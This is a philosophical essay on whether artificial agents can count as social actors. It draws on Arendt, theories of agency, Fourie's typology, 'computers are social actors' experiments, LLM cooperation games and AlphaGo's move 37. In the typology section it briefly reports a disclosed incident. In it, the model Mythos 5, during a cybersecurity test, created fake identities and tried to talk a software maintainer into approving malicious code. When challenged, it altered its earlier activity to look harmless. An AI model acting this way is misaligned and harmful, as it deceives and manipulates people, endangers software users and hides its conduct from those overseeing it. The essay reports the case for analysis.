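# Whether artificial agents can count as actors in a shared social world

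## What it takes to be an actor

In social and political theory, an actor is a participant in a shared world who starts things, whom others address and answer, and whom they hold responsible for what follows. Adults are undisputed actors, but there is some dispute about organisations. Artificial agents are machine systems that pursue goals by acting on their surroundings with some independence from moment-to-moment human direction. They now start tasks, publish text under their own names, and write to people and to one another, so whether machines can be actors has become a practical question. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, and a bill in Argentina provides for companies run by AI.

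Philosophers disagree about whether artificial agents can be actors partly because they disagree about what action is. The loosest accounts treat anything that changes the course of events as an actor, including a speed bump. In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt defines acting as beginning something among equals and thereby showing who one is. Much of what people do in a working day doesn't meet that standard. The choice of account can determine whether machines count as actors before anyone examines one, which is a reason to examine the accounts first.

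### Agent, actor, person, and being whose welfare matters

People who argue about the status of AI often confuse four notions, of which "agent" is the least demanding. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, cites the philosopher Christian List's definition of an agent as something that has some picture of how things are, some preference about how they should be, and the ability to act on its surroundings based on both. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat, aims for a clean floor and steers around obstacles comes close to meeting this definition, which doesn't require anyone to take notice of the agent.

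An actor is an agent with a place among others who address it, respond to it and hold it answerable. A castaway on an empty island is still an agent, but not an actor, because nobody else is there. Accounts differ on how much this status depends on the others and how much on the agent itself. On a relational account, an entity's standing depends on how others relate to it as well as on its inner properties.

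"Person" has a legal use and a moral one. The law confers legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Fourie distinguishes it from legal agency, the ability to create, alter or end rights and duties through one's actions. A newborn can own a house but cannot sell it, while a company can do both through the people who act for it. In moral philosophy, "person" usually means a being with a certain worth or with certain capacities, such as reasoning about how to live, and the law cannot confer these.

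Philosophers call a being a moral patient if its welfare matters, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. A mouse in pain is a moral patient, regardless of what it can do for others.

Even in ordinary cases, the four do not always occur together. A newborn has welfare and legal personality but is barely an agent. A company is a legal person and, on List's view, an agent, yet most people would deny that it can suffer. So proof that a chatbot feels something would not make it an actor, and neither would a statute that let it own property. Consciousness matters to whether something is an actor only on accounts of action that require it.

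### Labour, work and action

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-Jewish political theorist. She fled Germany in 1933 and worked for Jewish refugee organisations in Paris before reaching the United States in 1941 (*Hannah Arendt*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). Her first major book was a study of Nazi and Stalinist rule, and Hiruta (2023), in *Hannah Arendt*, reads much of her later work as a continuing attempt to understand how such rule came about. She believed that the concentration camps were meant both to kill people and to turn them into creatures that only react, like the dogs in Pavlov's experiments. The capacity that such treatment destroys, the ability to begin something spontaneously, is central to *The Human Condition*.

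In that book she divides the active life into labour, work and action, and matches each with a condition under which people live. Labour, such as cooking, cleaning and harvesting, keeps the body alive. People consume its results almost at once, and it never ends. Its condition is life itself. Work makes things that last, such as tables, houses and works of art. The maker follows a model conceived beforehand and stops when the product is finished. Together these products give people a stable world of objects, and she calls the condition of work worldliness. Action, which includes speech, takes place directly between people, without things as intermediaries. Its condition is plurality, which means living among equals, each of whom differs from everyone else.

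Baking bread, for instance, is labour, and building the oven is work. Proposing at a village meeting that the households share the oven is action. The proposal addresses other people, nobody could have derived it from the need for bread, and its outcome depends on how the others reply. Arendt's own examples are on a larger scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they include the American Revolution, the Paris Commune of 1871, the French Resistance and the Hungarian revolt of 1956. More surprisingly, the Greeks, as Arendt describes them, counted lawmaking as work. They saw a lawgiver much like the builder of the city wall, as a craftsman whom a city could hire from abroad and who had to finish the job before political life could start.

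### Equals who differ, and newcomers who begin

In Arendt's account of plurality, people must be equal to understand one another and plan for those who will come after them, but they must also be distinct to need speech, since signals would be enough to convey identical wants. Two bolts from the same box are merely separate things, while two dogs also vary. Human beings can, in addition, express their difference and communicate themselves, whereas an animal communicates only hunger or fear, and this turns variation into uniqueness. If people were endlessly reproducible copies of one model, she writes, action would be an unnecessary luxury.

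Natality is Arendt's word for the capacity to begin something new, which she roots in the fact that each person comes into the world as a newcomer. Because newcomers are themselves beginnings, they can begin things. When they speak and act, they insert themselves into the human world, which she likens to a second birth in which a person takes on the bare fact of the first. Necessity does not force them to do this, as it forces them to labour, nor does usefulness prompt it, as it prompts work. The company of others may stimulate it but never determines it.

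For Hannah Arendt, to act is to begin something that nobody could have expected from what went before, but surprise alone does not make an action. Following Augustine, she distinguishes the beginning of the world from the beginning of a human being, which is the beginning of somebody who is himself a beginner. Initiative in this sense means starting a course of action oneself. A machine that produces an astonishing result on a task somebody else has set may create something new without taking initiative.

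Acting also reveals who the doer is. Arendt distinguishes this "who" from "what" somebody is, meaning the qualities, gifts and shortcomings that a person shares with others. People who try to say who a friend is end up listing what she is. Others can see a person's "who", but it mostly stays hidden from the person, like the spirit in Greek religion that looks over a man's shoulder and is visible only to those he meets. It becomes tangible only in a life story, which is why Arendt says that people know better who Socrates was, though he wrote nothing, than who Aristotle was, though his opinions fill volumes. She holds that a deed is meaningless without a "who" attached to it, whereas a work of art keeps its significance even when nobody knows the artist's name.

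### The web of relationships

Every new action takes place among earlier ones. People talk mostly about things that lie between them, such as a field, a wage or a war. What they have said and done to one another forms a second, less tangible layer over these shared objects, which Arendt calls the web of human relationships. Because the web is full of conflicting wills, an action almost never achieves its purpose. Instead, it produces a story with no author, and one can at best identify the person who started it.

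For Hannah Arendt, a "space of appearance" arises wherever people speak and act together. In this space, they can see, hear and judge one another. Her model was the Greek city-state, though she means the gathering of people rather than the place. Unlike a building, the space vanishes when people disperse or fall silent.

Power, as she uses the word, keeps the space in existence. It arises between people who act together, and nobody can own or store it. Strength belongs to one individual in isolation, and violence relies on instruments. Violence can destroy power but cannot replace it, which is why she thinks tyrants, who isolate their subjects from one another and themselves from their subjects, end up making everyone powerless. It follows that intelligence, speed and control of equipment, however great, do not measure power in this sense, and she puts brain power on the same level as muscle.

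### Promising and forgiving

Action among equals is unpredictable for two reasons. People cannot guarantee today who they will be tomorrow, and others can respond to each deed with new actions of their own, in a chain with no natural end. Action is also irreversible. A carpenter can break up a bad table, but nobody can undo a deed, including the many with consequences the doer neither intended nor foresaw.

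Arendt finds the remedies within action itself. The remedy for unpredictability is promising, which leaves the future uncertain but creates islands of reliability in it. People who have bound themselves to an agreed purpose can to that extent treat the future as if it were present. She adds that promises lose their binding power once people try to cover the whole future with them. Promising also lets a person keep her identity over time, because others confirm that the person who must now keep the promise is the one who made it.

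Forgiveness is a remedy for the irreversibility of action. Without it, a person would remain confined to a single deed and its consequences forever. Revenge is a predictable reaction that continues the chain of consequences, whereas forgiveness is a reaction nobody can predict, and it frees both parties from what happened. People forgive a deed for the sake of the person who did it, so forgiving, like acting, concerns a "who". Punishment is an alternative to forgiveness because it also tries to end something that could go on without limit. Arendt observes that people cannot forgive what they cannot punish.

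Nobody can forgive himself or feel bound by a promise he has made only to himself. Both remedies therefore require at least two parties, each of whom persists long enough, and is identifiable enough, for a promise or a wrong to be attributed to them later. We can ask whether an artificial agent meets this requirement without first settling what goes on inside it.

### Robots and computers in 1958

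*The Human Condition* mentions machines in a handful of places, and quotation can make the remarks look more decisive than they are. In the prologue, Arendt considers the possibility that scientists will be able to do things that people can no longer put into words. People would then need machines to think and speak for them, and would become slaves of their own know-how. Her worry is what people would lose, and she takes no position on whether the machines would really speak. In the section on the instruments of work, in a passage reproduced on the website For Work / Against Work, she calls modern labour tools "mute robots" and contrasts them with the slaves of antiquity, whom their owners classed as speaking instruments. Owners had to oppress these slaves, who could speak, whereas the tools need no oppression.

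She discusses computers at the end of the chapter on work, in section 23. There she distinguishes thought, which has no aim outside itself, from cognition, which pursues a definite aim and stops when it has reached it. She separates both from logical reasoning, which includes deducing, applying rules to cases and drawing out chains of conclusions. Logical reasoning is a kind of brain power, and tests can measure it as other devices measure bodily strength. If human beings were merely animals with superior brain power, she argues, the new electronic machines would be homunculi, little artificial men. She sees them instead as substitutes for labour power, like other machines. They break an operation into its simplest parts, for instance by replacing multiplication with repeated addition, and their advantage is speed. In her view, they prove that Hobbes was wrong to regard reckoning with consequences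 as the highest human capacity.

The description of the hardware is dated, but the argument does not depend much on it, because its main premise is that measured intelligence belongs to "what" somebody is. On this view, a machine that outdid every human on every test would still have shown only "what" it is, so progress on benchmarks neither confirms nor refutes her argument. A machine that showed some capacity other than brain power might count against it, but she offers no test for such a capacity.

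In section 24 of *The Human Condition*, Arendt writes that without speech, action would lose its subject, and "not acting men but performing robots" would achieve things that remained incomprehensible in human terms. If doers had no words to identify themselves and announce what they do, have done and intend to do, only a performance would remain. The robots represent a doer who explains nothing. Arendt was not considering a robot that talks, so the line cannot by itself exclude a language model, which produces fluent text. But the same section does contain an obstacle for such systems. She grants that speech is useful for passing on information, but says that a sign language could replace it for that purpose. In propaganda, too, words become one more means to an end and reveal nobody. Producing sentences therefore counts as speaking in her sense only if the sentences reveal somebody.

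She also holds that an electronic computer cannot foretell the future, because the meaning of a deed depends on a story that other people have yet to continue. If the only difficulty were working out all the logical consequences of a deed, a computer could predict what will happen.

### Exclusion by definition or by features

There is good evidence that Arendt rules machines out by how she defines her terms, rather than because of something machines lack. For her, natality is human birth, and people are equal because they are all human. She also states that only man can express his distinctness. A machine fails these conditions whatever it does. If she had no other grounds for excluding machines, we could learn nothing about them from her account that we had not already assumed.

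Other passages suggest that something other than species membership explains acting. Arendt insists that the human condition is not the same as human nature, and doubts that people have a nature that anyone but a god could define. People who emigrated to another planet and lived under conditions entirely of their own making would still be human, she argues, although action as we know it would make no sense there. Even on Earth, a human being can be unable to act. She calls a life without speech and action "literally dead to the world", and the inmates whom the concentration camps had reduced to reflexes were human beings who could no longer begin anything.

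In her argument, birth matters because it brings a newcomer whom nothing before him explains, and she says outright that people can do the unexpected because each of them is unique. Equality lets people understand each other and plan together, and distinctness gives them something to say. A machine could in principle meet functional versions of these three conditions, and researchers can investigate whether any machine does. Birth is the hardest to restate in functional terms, because in her account it supplies a body, a beginning nobody designed and a life that ends, and it is hard to say which of these her argument could do without. Mass-produced software faces a further difficulty, because she says action would have no point if people were endless repetitions of one model.

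Reading the conditions functionally goes beyond the book, since she never asked whether artificial agents can be actors. But it keeps most of her reasons, whereas the definitional reading makes her account useless for answering that question. On the functional reading, anyone who uses her account to argue that machines can't be actors has to show that machines lack the required features.

### Beginning as response, and a demanding ideal

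Much depends on how radical a beginning has to be. In *The Rule of the People*, the political theorist Patchen Markell (2006) argues that an event is a beginning less because it departs from the past than because people are attuned to it as something that has happened, that they cannot take back, and that calls for a response. The usual reading instead treats a beginning as an almost miraculous break with whatever came before. For Markell, the opposite of beginning is a condition in which people no longer see events as occasions to do something, rather than continuity with the past.

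Arendt's text gives Markell's reading some support. She points out that Greek and Latin each had two verbs for acting, one for setting something in motion and one for carrying it through, and that the leader who began an enterprise depended on others to finish it. Only later did beginning come to mean giving orders and finishing come to mean obeying them. On Markell's reading, a machine's output doesn't have to come from nowhere to count as action, because no human deed does either. The test is whether others treat the output as a move that they must answer. That test is too broad on its own, since a flood also calls for a response, so Arendt's requirement that a beginning be somebody's beginning is still needed.

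Other critics think Arendt's whole ideal is too remote from ordinary life. Hiruta explains that she separates politics so sharply from biological need that relieving poverty and protecting public health, which take up much of the time of modern parliaments, count as housekeeping. He adds that citizens of today's democracies hardly ever act or speak in her sense, and that their main political act is to vote, alone and in silence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to her idea of "the social", the sphere in which household concerns have become public. It argues that by treating the economy as an enlarged household, she overlooks economic power and exploitation, and cannot account for the struggles that turned supposedly private matters into questions of justice. Arendt partly concedes the criticism that her ideal is remote, writing that most people do not live in the space of appearance.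 Her examples range from the slave and the foreigner in antiquity to the jobholder and businessman of her own day.

This objection matters for machines because of the standard it would set. If only founders of republics act, then showing that software does not act fails to distinguish it from nearly everyone. Arendt's book also supports a more modest reading, in which every human activity involves some initiative, people disclose themselves even when wholly absorbed in a practical aim, and the smallest act in the most limited circumstances can have boundless consequences. Margaret Canovan, in her introduction to the 1998 edition, likewise warns against reading the book as a recommendation to live heroically. The fair comparison for an artificial agent is with a colleague or neighbour who says something and stands by it. Even on this modest reading, Arendt's split between need and action leaves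 a puzzle, since a machine has no hunger to rise above. She considered freedom from need a precondition of politics but never claimed that it was enough.

### Three thinner accounts

Analytic philosophers usually start from intention. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man pumping poisoned water into the cistern of a house. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the cistern and making a clicking noise. He can give a reason for pumping, but if asked why he is making the noise, he may say he had not noticed it. What he does is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Donald Davidson used this idea to define agency, holding that a person is the agent of an event if it is intentional under at least one description. Someone who flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a burglar has therefore still alerted the burglar, though he did not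 intend to. According to Fourie, Davidson also required that the agent's reason, a favourable attitude paired with a belief, both make sense of the action and cause it.

Suppose a coding agent deletes a folder and reports that it did so to free disk space. This is the right form of answer to "why?", but on Davidson's view one must still ask whether the stated reason caused the deletion or the system composed it afterwards, and whether the system has attitudes and beliefs at all. Fourie reports that the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez, writing about companies, held that individual people have intentions literally and other entities have them only in an "as-if" sense. A sceptic can apply the same distinction to artificial agents. Either way, the account concerns a single agent and its reasons, so our castaway could satisfy it completely.

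Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define an agent by three criteria, none of which requires mental states. An agent is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without an immediate outside stimulus, and adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. A spam filter meets all three criteria because it receives and sorts mail, runs its own updates, and revises its sorting rules when users correct it. Whether something qualifies also depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. The filter may seem adaptable to a user, but a programmer who can see the whole learning procedure may find only fixed rules.

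Floridi restated the position in 2025, arguing that AI is best understood as agency without intelligence and that human agency is only one of several forms. The definition is easy to apply because it leaves out everything that makes agency matter between people, such as the ability to judge one's own mistakes, which the filter lacks. Fourie contrasts it with the view of the enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things. For them, an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, have norms that arise from its own conditions of survival, and actively regulate its exchange with the environment. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros have applied these conditions to current large language models and concluded that they are not agents.

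The sociologist Bruno Latour defines actors most broadly. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), he counts anything that modifies a state of affairs by making a difference to it. His example from earlier work is a speed bump on a campus. The bump makes drivers slow down to protect their suspension, whereas a sign relies on their concern for students. The bump does part of a police officer's job, so a sociologist who left it out would misdescribe the traffic. By this definition, artificial agents are clearly actors, but so are the servers they run on. Latour's approach is good for tracing how people, software and paperwork produced a result. It doesn't settle whom to blame, because his actors include things nobody blames, such as speed bumps.

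### A typology of AI agency

Fourie asks what type of agency a system might have, while others ask whether it has any or how much. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and held by humans or non-humans. The eight possible combinations fall into three classes according to how widely people accept them.

| Combination | Typical candidate | Fourie's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult who can tell right from wrong | Conventional |
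| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs contracts and answers in court | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A company | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation, for its past wrongs | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A group, in a claim for reparations | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A company with moral duties of its own | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal; possibly an AI system | Controversial |
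| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

Fourie aims to show that a thing's acts can have legal consequences (the seventh row) without its meeting the high bar for moral agency (the eighth), which he thinks any AI technology is unlikely to meet. He is responding to a set of security incidents. In one, which the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed, Anthropic's then unreleased model Mythos 5 was pursuing a goal in a cybersecurity test when it researched the human maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to talk a maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie argues that an outcome is harder to attribute to a particular person when nobody specifically instructed the steps that led to it.

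The distinction between legal and moral agency is useful, and people who deny that machines are moral agents can accept it. The argument from attribution (assigning an act, or responsibility for it, to someone) is weaker. When no single employee is to blame for a disaster, courts can hold the company responsible, and they could do the same when software causes harm. Fourie accepts that existing forms of agency may be enough where an act can be attributed to developers, executives or firms, and claims only that they will not cover every case. Legal status would also be weak evidence that a system is an actor, because legislators can make an entity liable without anyone expecting it to explain itself or make promises.

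### Five questions

None of these accounts is sufficient on its own. The thin ones readily count artificial agents as actors but barely cover standing among others. Arendt discusses that standing at length but assumes that the participants are human. Her conditions, interpreted functionally, provide five questions to ask about any candidate, which may meet some of the conditions but not others.

1. Does it begin things? A new result on somebody else's task is not enough. One has to know who set the course, and whether the system could have started or declined it. Markell's reading adds that others must be able to take the deed up and carry it further.

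2. Is it a distinct someone? The thing to look for is a "who" that stays the same from one encounter to the next and differs from every other, so that a story can attach to it. A name on an account does not supply this, and neither does a list of capabilities.

3. Can it answer for its words? An actor identifies itself in what it says and can respond when others ask why. Anscombe and Davidson make this stricter: the reasons it gives should be the ones on which it acted.

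4. Can it bear consequences and be bound? Whoever makes a promise has to be there when it falls due. Punishing and forgiving likewise need somebody to whom the deed still belongs. If every consequence falls on an owner or a developer, they are the ones who carry the burden of action.

5. Do others have reason to treat it as an equal participant? Equality here does not mean equal ability. It means that each side can understand the other, make claims on it and accept claims from it. The word "reason" matters, because people may treat a machine as one of their own out of habit, or because its makers designed it to have that effect.

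## Experiments in which people treated computers as social actors

In the 1990s, communication researchers at Stanford University began testing whether people apply social rules to machines. They repeated experiments on how people treat one another, with a computer in place of one of the people. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, drew on thirty-five studies to argue that people respond to computers, television and other media much as they respond to real people and places. This line of research became known as "computers are social actors". The phrase means that people behave towards a computer as they would towards a social actor, which they could do whether or not the computer is one.

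### The politeness experiment

The best-known study relied on ordinary manners. People tend to answer more kindly when someone asks how he is doing than when a third party asks about him. Reeves and Nass give the example of Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who used to ask crowds "How am I doing?" and could expect a friendlier answer than a newspaper's pollster would get.

In the book's account, twenty-two people came to a laboratory one at a time to use a black-and-white computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented twenty facts about Americans, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and after each one the participants said how much they already knew about it. The researchers had told them that their answers would affect which facts came next, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order. The computer then tested them, marked their answers, and displayed a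 message praising its own performance as a tutor.

Half the participants rated the session on the computer they had just used, while the other half answered the same questions on another computer across the room. Nothing else differed between the groups. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings on twenty of the twenty-two adjectives, which included "competent", "fair" and "friendly". Their ratings also varied less, which is consistent with politeness, since polite answers tend to be alike. The journal version, *Are people polite to computers?* (1999), reports the same pattern but describes a different sample of thirty people, who answered on the same computer, a different computer or a paper questionnaire. When the researchers repeated the study with speech instead of text, people were no more polite than before.

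Afterwards, every participant denied having been polite to a computer and said they never would be. All of them used computers daily and many wrote programs, so they were unlikely to believe that the machine had feelings. Reeves and Nass concluded that the response is automatic. For most of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, and in their view "old brains" still make that assumption. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) likewise describes people as mindlessly applying social rules to computers.

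Colleagues suggested that the participants were being polite to the programmer rather than to the computer. Reeves and Nass replied that nobody reported thinking of a programmer, and that people who used two computers assumed one person had programmed both. The assumption of a shared programmer is a good reason to reject the suggestion, because politeness towards that person should have raised the ratings of both computers. The participants' reports are a weaker reason, because Reeves and Nass argue elsewhere in their book that people cannot observe these responses in themselves.

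In other studies, too, a few cues were enough to prompt social responses. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave computers dominant or submissive "personalities" through a minimal set of cues, and reported that their 48 participants responded to the computers as they would to people with similar personalities. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, an early study in the series, found that people treated different voices as distinct agents.

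The politeness experiment compares one computer with another. It can therefore show that people apply a social rule to machines, but not that they apply it as strongly as they do to people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found early evidence that they don't, since participants worked harder to make a good impression on a supposedly human interviewer than on a computer one.

### The 2023 replication

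If the response comes from how human brains evolved, it should not have changed in thirty years. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this by repeating the politeness experiment at a Dutch university with the original scripts. Of her 132 participants, 74 rated the tutoring on the computer that gave it and 58 on an identical one in the next room. She chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, whereas the original study, by her count, had only ten people per condition.

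| | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, original study | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Mean rating, replication | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings, original study | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Spread of ratings, replication | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Neither difference in the replication was statistically significant (p = 0.852 for the mean ratings). Heyselaar's explanation is that computers have lost their novelty. The original participants knew computers as machines for e-mail and word processing, so one that taught them and commented on its own teaching was new to them, but it was no longer new by 2022. She suggests that people may likewise stop responding socially to chatbots and robots as they get used to them.

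Heyselaar also suggests that her participants may have been polite on both machines because people now often assume that all computers are connected. The ratings fit this idea fairly well, since both groups scored about as high as the polite group in the original study. If courtesy had disappeared, both might have scored nearer 4.5. But comparing averages across two countries and three decades is risky, and the original difference was uncertain because each group had only ten people.

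We can learn little about language models from the replication. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the original experiments typically used single sessions with fixed-rule computers, whereas current chatbots are personalised and carry over information from earlier exchanges. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites the failed replication but still predicts that people will apply social rules to chatbots, which are new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer.

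### Games with language models, bots and robots

Newer experiments compare machines with people, often in games played for money. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players earn the most in total if both cooperate, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 participants play such a game. Some played against other people and some against agents built on large language models, and the researchers told them which. They played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing.

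The researchers made each agent selfish, cooperative or fair. Selfish agents looked after themselves, and cooperative agents always helped. Fair agents balanced both players' interests with a slight preference for their own, and sometimes broke their word. People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans, and the difference was not significant (d = −0.11, p = 0.3). They cooperated clearly less with selfish agents and with cooperative ones. But people who had agreed to cooperate broke their promises to agents more often than to humans, even when the agent was fair.

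People are also less generous when they know machines are present. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, placed 2,192 participants in groups of two people and two simple scripted bots. Each member learned how generous the next member had been to somebody else, and could then give that member up to ten tokens. Some participants knew about the bots, while others believed everyone was human. The bots followed the same rule in both conditions, yet participants who knew about them gave about half a token less on average. The difference was concentrated among those whose tokens went to a known bot. In another experiment, people were less willing to help someone who had helped a bot than someone who had helped a person.

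Culture also affects how people treat artificial agents. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States in two such games. Americans cooperated less with AI partners than with people, and felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt the same about exploiting either. The Japanese data date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so attitudes may have shifted.

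In *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) had 32 people live with a small toy robot called Cozmo for three days. Before and after, participants chose one object from a set of three, such as two blue pens and a black one, knowing that Cozmo would choose next. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the other party a choice of colour. Participants found Cozmo more humanlike after three days but were no more considerate towards it. They may have thought that a robot has no use for a pen. In a second study, 200 people chose among items that others had rated about equally useful to robots and humans, such as USB keys and routers. These participants did make considerate choices, with no significant difference between robot and human partners, though the robot was only a picture with a description.

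Everyday politeness seems less stable. *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) studied it in a controlled experiment with 1,684 participants. According to *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), the experiment found that people's politeness towards AI declines during an interaction, and faster than it does between humans. *Talking Past the Machine* also cites evidence that rude prompts produce worse answers, so courtesy to a chatbot can have practical motives. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) notes that polite phrasing normally protects the listener's "face", or social self-image, and that chatbots have no face to protect.

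People apply social rules to machines, but usually less strongly than they do to other people. How much less depends on how the machine behaves, where the people interacting with it live, and whether they think it needs anything.

### The relational argument

Some philosophers think that how people treat machines matters to what machines are owed. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, refers to relational approaches such as that of Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, which emphasise the moral significance of interaction. An argument for extending standing to machines on this basis could run as follows:

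1. Nobody can observe another being's inner life directly, so tests for consciousness or understanding cannot settle who has standing.
2. In practice, people settle it through the way they live with others. A family gives its dog a name and mourns its death but eats pigs, without having compared the inner lives of the two animals.
3. Standing therefore depends on relations as well as on inner properties.
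4. People already relate to some machines as partners in conversation and cooperation.
5. So those machines have some standing.

The experiments support only step 4, and only partly. If standing closely followed treatment, the same AI partner would have more standing in Japan than in the United States. A desktop computer would have had some in 1994 and, on Heyselaar's reading, lost it by 2022 without changing in any relevant way. A defender could accept this, since a guest has standing in one house that he lacks next door, but standing would then depend partly on how used people are to a device.

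Step 3 also doesn't follow from step 2, which describes what people do. The example of the dog and the pig could equally show that people treat pigs wrongly. The difficulty in step 1 is real, but imperfect evidence about a being's capacities is still evidence. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that people owe machines some consideration, whereas an actor must also answer others and keep its word.

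### Mistakes, manipulation and recognition

People can treat something as a participant by mistake. Reeves and Nass retell a story about the entertainer Shari Lewis, who brought her hand puppet, Lamb Chop, to a hearing of the US Congress on television violence. Lewis made a statement through the puppet, and a senator then asked her whether she agreed with Lamb Chop. The question briefly gave the puppet a place in the discussion, though Lewis had supplied all its words. Reeves and Nass's explanation of their findings further weakens the relational argument, because if brains respond socially to anything that gives the right cues, the response is poor evidence about what is giving them.

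Companies can also elicit social responses on purpose. A company that wants customers to confide in its chatbot can make it warmer and more attentive. If being treated as a social participant were enough to be one, the company could turn the chatbot into a participant just by making those changes.

Defenders of the relational account can reply that standing among humans also depends on recognition, as some theories of personhood hold. People answer a stranger's greeting without first checking whether she is conscious. A promise needs someone to accept it, and a person whom everyone ignores has no influence at a meeting, however well she speaks. If recognition matters this much among people, requiring proof that machines have an inner life looks like a double standard.

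As the reply says, others can withhold a place in a conversation, and no inner property guarantees one, but it doesn't follow that recognition is enough. Slave owners refused to treat the people they enslaved as participants in public life. The refusal was wrong because those people could already speak, judge and make promises. If recognition alone created standing, they would have had no claim to standing until others recognized them. People can therefore be wrong to give recognition as well as to refuse it.

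Recognition also has to be something people would endorse. Participants in the politeness experiment denied being polite to the computer, so their ratings look more like a reflex than an acknowledgement. The cooperation that Wang and colleagues observed is better evidence of recognition, because their participants knew they were dealing with machines, had time to think, and distinguished fair from selfish conduct. But they met a new partner in every round, so nobody could hold a partner to an earlier promise. They were also more willing to break a promise to a machine than to a person, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as an equal.

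### Design effects

Klenk explains why people respond socially to generative AI, without assuming anything about the AI's inner life. He uses the concept of an affordance, a feature of an object that makes a certain response natural to its users, as the shape of a chair makes it natural to sit on. Generative AI makes it natural for people to experience its outputs as if someone had meant them. Klenk calls this affordance "experience-as-real", and it doesn't depend on believing that the system is conscious. Conversational interfaces, apparent memory and synthetic voices can strengthen it. He stresses that these responses do not imply that the systems have the qualities they seem to have.

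People can continue to treat computers as social actors even after reflecting on it. Klenk notes that some scholars deny that AI can be an author because it lacks intention and understanding, yet others propose co-authorship, a role that also normally belongs to humans. Users can also become attached to chatbots. In Klenk's opening example, a woman in a café confides in an old friend, a chatbot that had once become forgetful and shallow until a fix restored it. Other users have felt grief when an update changed a companion they relied on. Klenk takes this to show that the reliance is real even when the object of attachment is not.

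If a system's design is enough to explain why people respond to it socially, their response is no evidence that it is a social actor. This doesn't prove that nothing lies behind the design, since people also learn their manners from others, and a charming person may still mean what she says. Varying the social cues and the abilities separately would give better evidence. Researchers could remove a system's voice, name and friendly tone, and see whether it still explained its decisions and kept its commitments. They could also keep the cues and remove the abilities. The Stanford tutor came close to this in the 1990s. It gave everyone the same facts and the same praise of itself, whatever they told it, and people were still polite to it.

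## Machine novelty and initiative

A cook whose employer asks for soup may serve one that nobody expected, find a way of making stock that other cooks copy, or quit and open a soup kitchen. The first is an unexpected result, the second is a new way of working, and only the third is a new undertaking. People who argue that machines can begin things usually point to unexpected results. Machines have produced many of these and a few new ways of working. But initiative, and the capacity to begin that Arendt calls natality, concern undertakings, so deciding whether a machine has them also requires asking who chose the problem.

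### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with eighteen world titles. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. A game can continue in far too many ways for a computer to examine them all, so AlphaGo had to pick out the promising ones.

It relied on two neural networks. The first had learned from millions of moves in human games to estimate how likely a person was to play each move. The second estimated who would win from a given position, and had learned this from games that versions of AlphaGo played against one another. A search combined the two by trying out continuations many thousands of times. In simplified form, each pass followed the move *a* with the highest value of

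Q(*a*) + c · P(*a*) / (1 + N(*a*))

where Q(*a*) is the average evaluation of the continuations tried after that move, P(*a*) is the estimated probability that a person would play it, N(*a*) is the number of times the search has already tried it, and c sets the weight of the second term. Moves that people often play therefore came up first, but the more often the search tried a move, the more its evaluation counted. AlphaGo then played the move the search had tried most.

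AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, on 10 March, astonished the experts. David Silver, who led the research, later checked the program's calculations and found that it had put the chance of a human playing that move at one in ten thousand. It played the move anyway because its evaluation of the move, which came from self-play, was high. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that training involved chance, so another copy of AlphaGo might never have explored such moves or learned their value.

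Michael Redmond, an American professional who commented on the match, called the game beautiful and innovative (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, said on a Google Arts & Culture page that the move went against all conventional teaching. According to Gigaom, Lee later called it "creative and beautiful". Gigaom also claims that the move lost Lee the game, but the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk, whom Hassabis quotes, blamed mistakes that Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time.

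Three days later, in the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which Redmond thought brilliant. AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and Lee won his only game of the match. Google gives the chance of a human playing move 78 as one in ten thousand too, so by that measure the two moves were equally unexpected. The measure is limited because it is the program's own estimate of what people do, and because most moves that rare are bad.

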